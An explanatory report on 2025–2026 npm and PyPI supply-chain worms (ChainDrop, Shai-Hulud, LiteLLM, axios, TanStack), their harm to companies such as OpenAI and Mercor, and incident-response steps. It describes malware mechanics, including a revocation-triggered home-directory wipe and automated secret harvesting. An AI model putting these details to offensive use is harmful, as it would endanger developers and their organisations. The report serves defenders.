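The download figures differ mainly because of one package. Elastic Security Labs gives 1.3 billion downloads a month, while *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) gives two billion. The five packages Elastic lists total about 1.36 billion and don't include file-entry-cache, which has another 557 million.

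Both totals count many installs three times. Marinho (2026), in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*, points out that the code checker ESLint depends on file-entry-cache, which depends on flat-cache, which depends on keyv. Installing ESLint once can therefore add a download to each of the three, which probably explains why each has about 150 million downloads a week.

These figures are also the packages' normal downloads, almost all of them of clean versions. The malicious keyv 6.0.0 was npm's latest version for about 100 minutes. At keyv's average rate, people and build runners would have downloaded it about 1.5 million times in that period across all versions, and only some of those downloads would have been of version 6. PyPI published download counts for the malicious LiteLLM releases, but npm does not seem to have done so for ChainDrop.

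| Measure | Published figure for ChainDrop | What it tells us |
|---|---|---|
| Infected packages | About 450 | How many packages the attacker and the worm could publish |
| Malicious versions | 1,381 to 2,251 | How often they published |
| Usual downloads | 1.3 or 2 billion a month | How popular the packages normally are |
| Public repositories for stolen data | 453, in five accounts | Possible thefts, some perhaps from earlier outbreaks |
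| Places where the malware ran | Ten environments seen by Unit 42; ten public build runs seen by Likhith | A minimum, limited to what each company could monitor |
| Losses of money or customer data | None that these analyses name | Very little, because victims may not have told anyone |

Nearly all these figures come from companies that sell protection against such attacks. Anyone can check the companies' package lists against the public registry, but only a victim can see most of what the malware stole. Government figures aren't independent either, since Singapore's agency refers readers to Socket for the full list.

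Some victims can still be identified with fair certainty. More than a dozen organisations, including Deliveroo, Qlik and ServiceTitan, had malicious versions published in their names, so somebody must have obtained working publishing rights from each of them.

Counts for the May outbreak agree more closely. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* gives 404 malicious versions, and Mend gives 403.

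Counts of affected organisations can mislead too. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, reports that the attack affected more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. But PyPI recorded only about 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM releases, so most of those pipelines can't have fetched the malware from PyPI. Some companies may have reused one download across many pipelines. More likely, the figure includes pipelines that used LiteLLM but never received a malicious release, or victims of other attacks in the same campaign.

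### Trust Wallet, Mercor and Mistral

The largest theft that a company has connected to one of these worms happened in December 2025. Attackers released a malicious version, 2.68, of Trust Wallet's Chrome extension for managing cryptocurrency. According to SC Media's *Nearly $8.5M pilfered from Trust Wallet in Shai Hulud malware attack*, they took almost $8.5 million from 2,520 wallets, or about $3,400 per wallet.

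The Hacker News (2025) reported that Trust Wallet thought Shai-Hulud 2.0 was probably responsible for the theft. The worm had exposed the GitHub secrets of Trust Wallet's developers in November. These gave the attacker the extension's source code and a key for uploading new versions to the Chrome Web Store without the company's review. The worm collected the secrets automatically, but people then had to prepare the malicious extension, so the theft came weeks after the outbreak ended.

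Mercor's losses are less clear. The company recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In early April 2026 it confirmed a breach linked to the LiteLLM attack, according to Fortune (2026). Unconfirmed reports suggested that the breach might have exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret AI projects. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reports that the company described itself as one of thousands affected.

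Whether or not those reports were right, Meta suspended its work with Mercor after the breach, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Mercor also faced a class action affecting more than 40,000 people.

Mistral traced the problem to one developer's device and closed its investigation on 14 May, three days after the worm reached its packages. The network-security company Aviatrix says the attackers copied nearly 5 gigabytes of internal code and threatened to leak it unless they found a buyer. Both accounts could be partly true, because one developer's GitHub token can give an attacker a lot of source code without giving access to the company's servers. But Aviatrix also says the attackers had lasting access to Mistral's infrastructure, which contradicts Mistral's findings. Mistral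 had better access to the evidence but also more reason to play the incident down.

LiteLLM avoided the May outbreak because it sends requests directly to Mistral's service instead of using the infected mistralai package.

### OpenAI's two exposures

OpenAI had to replace the signing certificate for its Mac apps twice in 2026. Computers use such a certificate to check that an app came from its stated maker, so someone who stole OpenAI's could have made malware look like ChatGPT.

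The first exposure came through axios, in an attack that security experts attribute to North Korean hackers, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack*. On 31 March, the GitHub Actions workflow that OpenAI used to sign its Mac apps downloaded and ran the malicious version of axios. The workflow had access to the certificate used to sign the ChatGPT desktop app, the coding tool Codex and the Atlas browser.

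OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concluded that the malware had probably not taken the certificate, partly because of when the malware ran and when the certificate was loaded into the job. OpenAI replaced the certificate anyway. It blamed a misconfigured workflow, which referred to a tool by a movable tag, as many of Trivy's users had done, and had no waiting period before using newly released packages.

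After that, OpenAI sped up its plans to add cooldowns and software that checks where new packages came from. In May, before that work was finished, the worm that attackers had released through TanStack's hijacked build process reached two employees' devices. Neither device had the new settings, which would have blocked the download, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026).

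The malware got into some of the internal code repositories that the two employees had access to and stole what OpenAI called limited credential material. OpenAI found no sign that the attackers had used those credentials, taken other code or reached customer data. It isolated the affected systems, ended login sessions, replaced every credential in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted releases of new code.

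Those repositories also held signing certificates for OpenAI's Mac, Windows, iPhone and Android apps. OpenAI had to replace them only days after 8 May, the deadline for Mac users to update to apps signed with the first replacement certificate. Mac users then had until 12 June to update again. OpenAI didn't cancel the old Mac certificate immediately because that could have stopped people from installing its genuine apps. In the meantime, it blocked new notarizations (the Apple approvals that Mac apps normally need) for anything signed with that certificate. OpenAI also told businesses that allow only approved Mac apps to update any rules that check its certificate.

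OpenAI's account is more detailed than most, and the company hired an outside forensics firm for both investigations. But finding no evidence of further theft doesn't prove there was none. ChainDrop, a later relative of the May worm, encrypted the data it stole, and Unit 42 notes that network records can show roughly how much data left a machine but not what the data was.

Across these cases, the number of infected packages is a poor guide to the harm.

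| Attack | How it spread | Infected packages | Best-documented harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shai-Hulud 2.0, November 2025 | Self-spreading | 796 | $8.5 million taken from Trust Wallet's users, probably with secrets the worm stole |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Operator | 1 | Mercor's breach and suspended contract |
| axios, March 2026 | Operator | 1 | OpenAI's first replacement of its Mac certificate |
| TanStack and later victims, May 2026 | Operator, then partly self-spreading | 172 | Credentials stolen from OpenAI |
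| ChainDrop, August 2026 | Operator, then mostly self-spreading | About 450 | Publishing rights stolen from more than a dozen organisations |

### What raises the stakes at an AI company

AI companies share suppliers, so one breach can affect several competitors. Mercor worked for at least three leading AI companies, and all three had to respond when attackers breached Mercor. OpenAI's certificates mattered as they would for any company whose apps run on many people's computers.

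Keys and logins for AI services are another target, as SANDWORM_MODE and ChainDrop showed. Most software companies now hold some, but those that build AI products are likely to hold more.

It is much less certain that attackers prefer AI companies. The attackers may have chosen LiteLLM for the keys that pass through it, though they also needed the credentials that Trivy had exposed. ChainDrop's largest groups of victims were business-software companies such as ServiceTitan and OneReach. A worm infects whatever packages its stolen tokens can publish, so an AI company among its victims may simply have installed an infected package.

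The most serious possible losses are still speculative. None of these companies has reported that anyone stole its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or tampered with a model's training. An attacker with a developer's stolen credentials might be able to do either, but this depends on how well the company separates its developers' machines from its training systems, which outsiders usually can't check.

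### The trigger that watches a stolen token

The usual response to a stolen password or token is to cancel it immediately, but some of these worms contain code that could make doing so dangerous.

A researcher using the name carlini warned that the TanStack malware contained code that deletes files, according to a report published by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. A background program on the victim's computer used a stolen GitHub token to contact GitHub every 60 seconds. If GitHub rejected the token because its owner had revoked it, the program deleted the user's home directory.

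ChainDrop contains a similar program, but its effect is unclear. Marinho found that it would run whatever instructions the attackers had supplied, which could delete files, install more malware or do nothing. It would then delete its own files, and it would remove itself after 24 hours in any case. Zscaler's *Tracking Shai-Hulud* lists deleting the victim's home directory among ChainDrop's main features, but later says this depends on the variant. Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026) found no built-in code for wiping files, though the attackers could have sent some.

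Analysts also disagree about whether ChainDrop ever installed the program. Unit 42 found an installer in the worm's code but nothing that would run it, so it treats the trigger as an unused capability. Datadog also calls it dormant. Microsoft says the worm tries to install the program when it falls back on GitHub to send out stolen data. Likhith and Marinho both say the worm installs it.

Unit 42, Microsoft, Datadog and StepSecurity all list the same digital fingerprint for the main payload, so they were looking at the same version of the worm. Unit 42 says in one place that nothing in the code runs the installer, but elsewhere it says only that it found no such step on the main route through the code. Microsoft could be describing a less common route, which may be the best explanation for their different accounts. None of these analyses describes a victim whose files the trigger deleted.

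The worm's code is heavily disguised, so such details are easy to misread. For example, Unit 42, Microsoft and Likhith all report that ChainDrop stops on Russian-language computers, but Datadog found that the language check can never take effect.

A company with an infected laptop can check for the program before revoking the GitHub token, without first resolving the disagreement. This takes some time but protects the developer's files if Microsoft is right.

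### From isolation to rebuilding

Suppose Elena, a developer, installed keyv 6.0.0 on her laptop. Marinho would first disconnect it from the network but leave it running, since switching it off would destroy evidence in its memory. Disconnecting it stops the malware from sending out more data. It also prevents the trigger from firing while the laptop is offline, because the malware can't detect that GitHub has rejected the token without reaching GitHub.

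The company's next step is to copy the evidence, including the malware and any instructions the attackers left for the trigger, without running either. It should do this within a day, before the trigger removes itself. The trigger's records include a start time, which helps the company work out how long the attackers had access.

Responders then remove the trigger, the infected packages and the planted VS Code and Claude Code settings, including any in other branches and repositories that the worm could change.

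Marinho would only then replace Elena's credentials, starting with the npm token because the worm uses it to spread. Microsoft recommends doing this from a clean machine, since malware on the laptop could steal the new credentials too. Elena's company must also cancel the old credentials.

The drawback of this order is that the attackers can use every stolen credential until the company cancels it. According to Marinho, the trigger watches only the GitHub token, so Elena's company could apparently cancel her npm and cloud credentials as soon as the laptop is offline. It could perhaps cancel the GitHub token then too, but this is dangerous if there is a second infected computer that nobody has found, because the trigger there could still be watching the same token. If the infected machine is a runner rented from GitHub, the company has no reason to wait, because GitHub discards the runner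 after the job and there are no files to save.

The company has to replace more than the passwords on Elena's laptop. Datadog Security Labs found that ChainDrop used stolen cloud credentials to fetch further secrets from Amazon's storage services in 17 regions. With a suitable GitHub token, it could also look through up to 100 repositories, add a temporary workflow that collected their secrets, and delete the workflow's branch. Secrets could therefore leak from projects that had never installed an infected package. The company's cloud and GitHub logs may show what the worm reached.

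Unit 42 advises checking every package that Elena's npm token could have changed, not only those on published lists. The company should also look for new repositories under its accounts and for releases that nobody remembers making.

Marinho recommends rebuilding any machine that ran the worm instead of cleaning it, because removing all the worm's known files might still leave something behind. Software built on an infected machine needs rebuilding too. Microsoft also recommends rebuilding the standard machine images that a company copies to make new build runners, because one infected image could infect every runner made from it.

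Old copies of an infected package can also bring the worm back. Unit 42 describes a case in which the "latest" label pointed to a clean version again, but lock files, caches and machine images still held the infected one. A lock file updated during an attack will continue to specify the malicious version. A company's private copy of the registry may still supply that version even after npm has deleted it.

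Marinho warns companies against checking only the people who ran npm's install command, since opening an infected repository could be enough to cause an infection. Those at risk could include a security engineer who downloads the project to investigate the attack, or a coding agent asked to look at it.

### Official advice and the duty to report

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore published its advice two days after ChainDrop appeared. It told companies to remove infected versions, rebuild affected systems, replace exposed credentials and check their cloud and code accounts for intruders. The advisory doesn't mention the trigger, but a company that followed the steps in order would have removed the trigger before cancelling any tokens. The agency also recommended provenance checks, which would not have stopped keyv 6.0.0 because its attestation was genuine.

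Under the main reporting laws, whether a company must report an infection usually depends on what the infection leads to. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, gives a company 72 hours to tell its regulator about a breach of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. A rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 gives listed companies four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after deciding that it matters to investors. A company that loses an npm token and cancels it the same day may have nothing to report under either rule.

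The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 fits these attacks better. It requires companies that sell software in the EU to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning about a severe incident affecting a product's security. These include incidents that could put malicious code into the product, which describes a hijacked release well. The Act set this duty to start on 11 September 2026, about five weeks after ChainDrop. Volunteers who don't publish software commercially are mostly exempt, although many popular packages depend on them. The reports go to government agencies, so the public may still hear about only a fraction of the victims.
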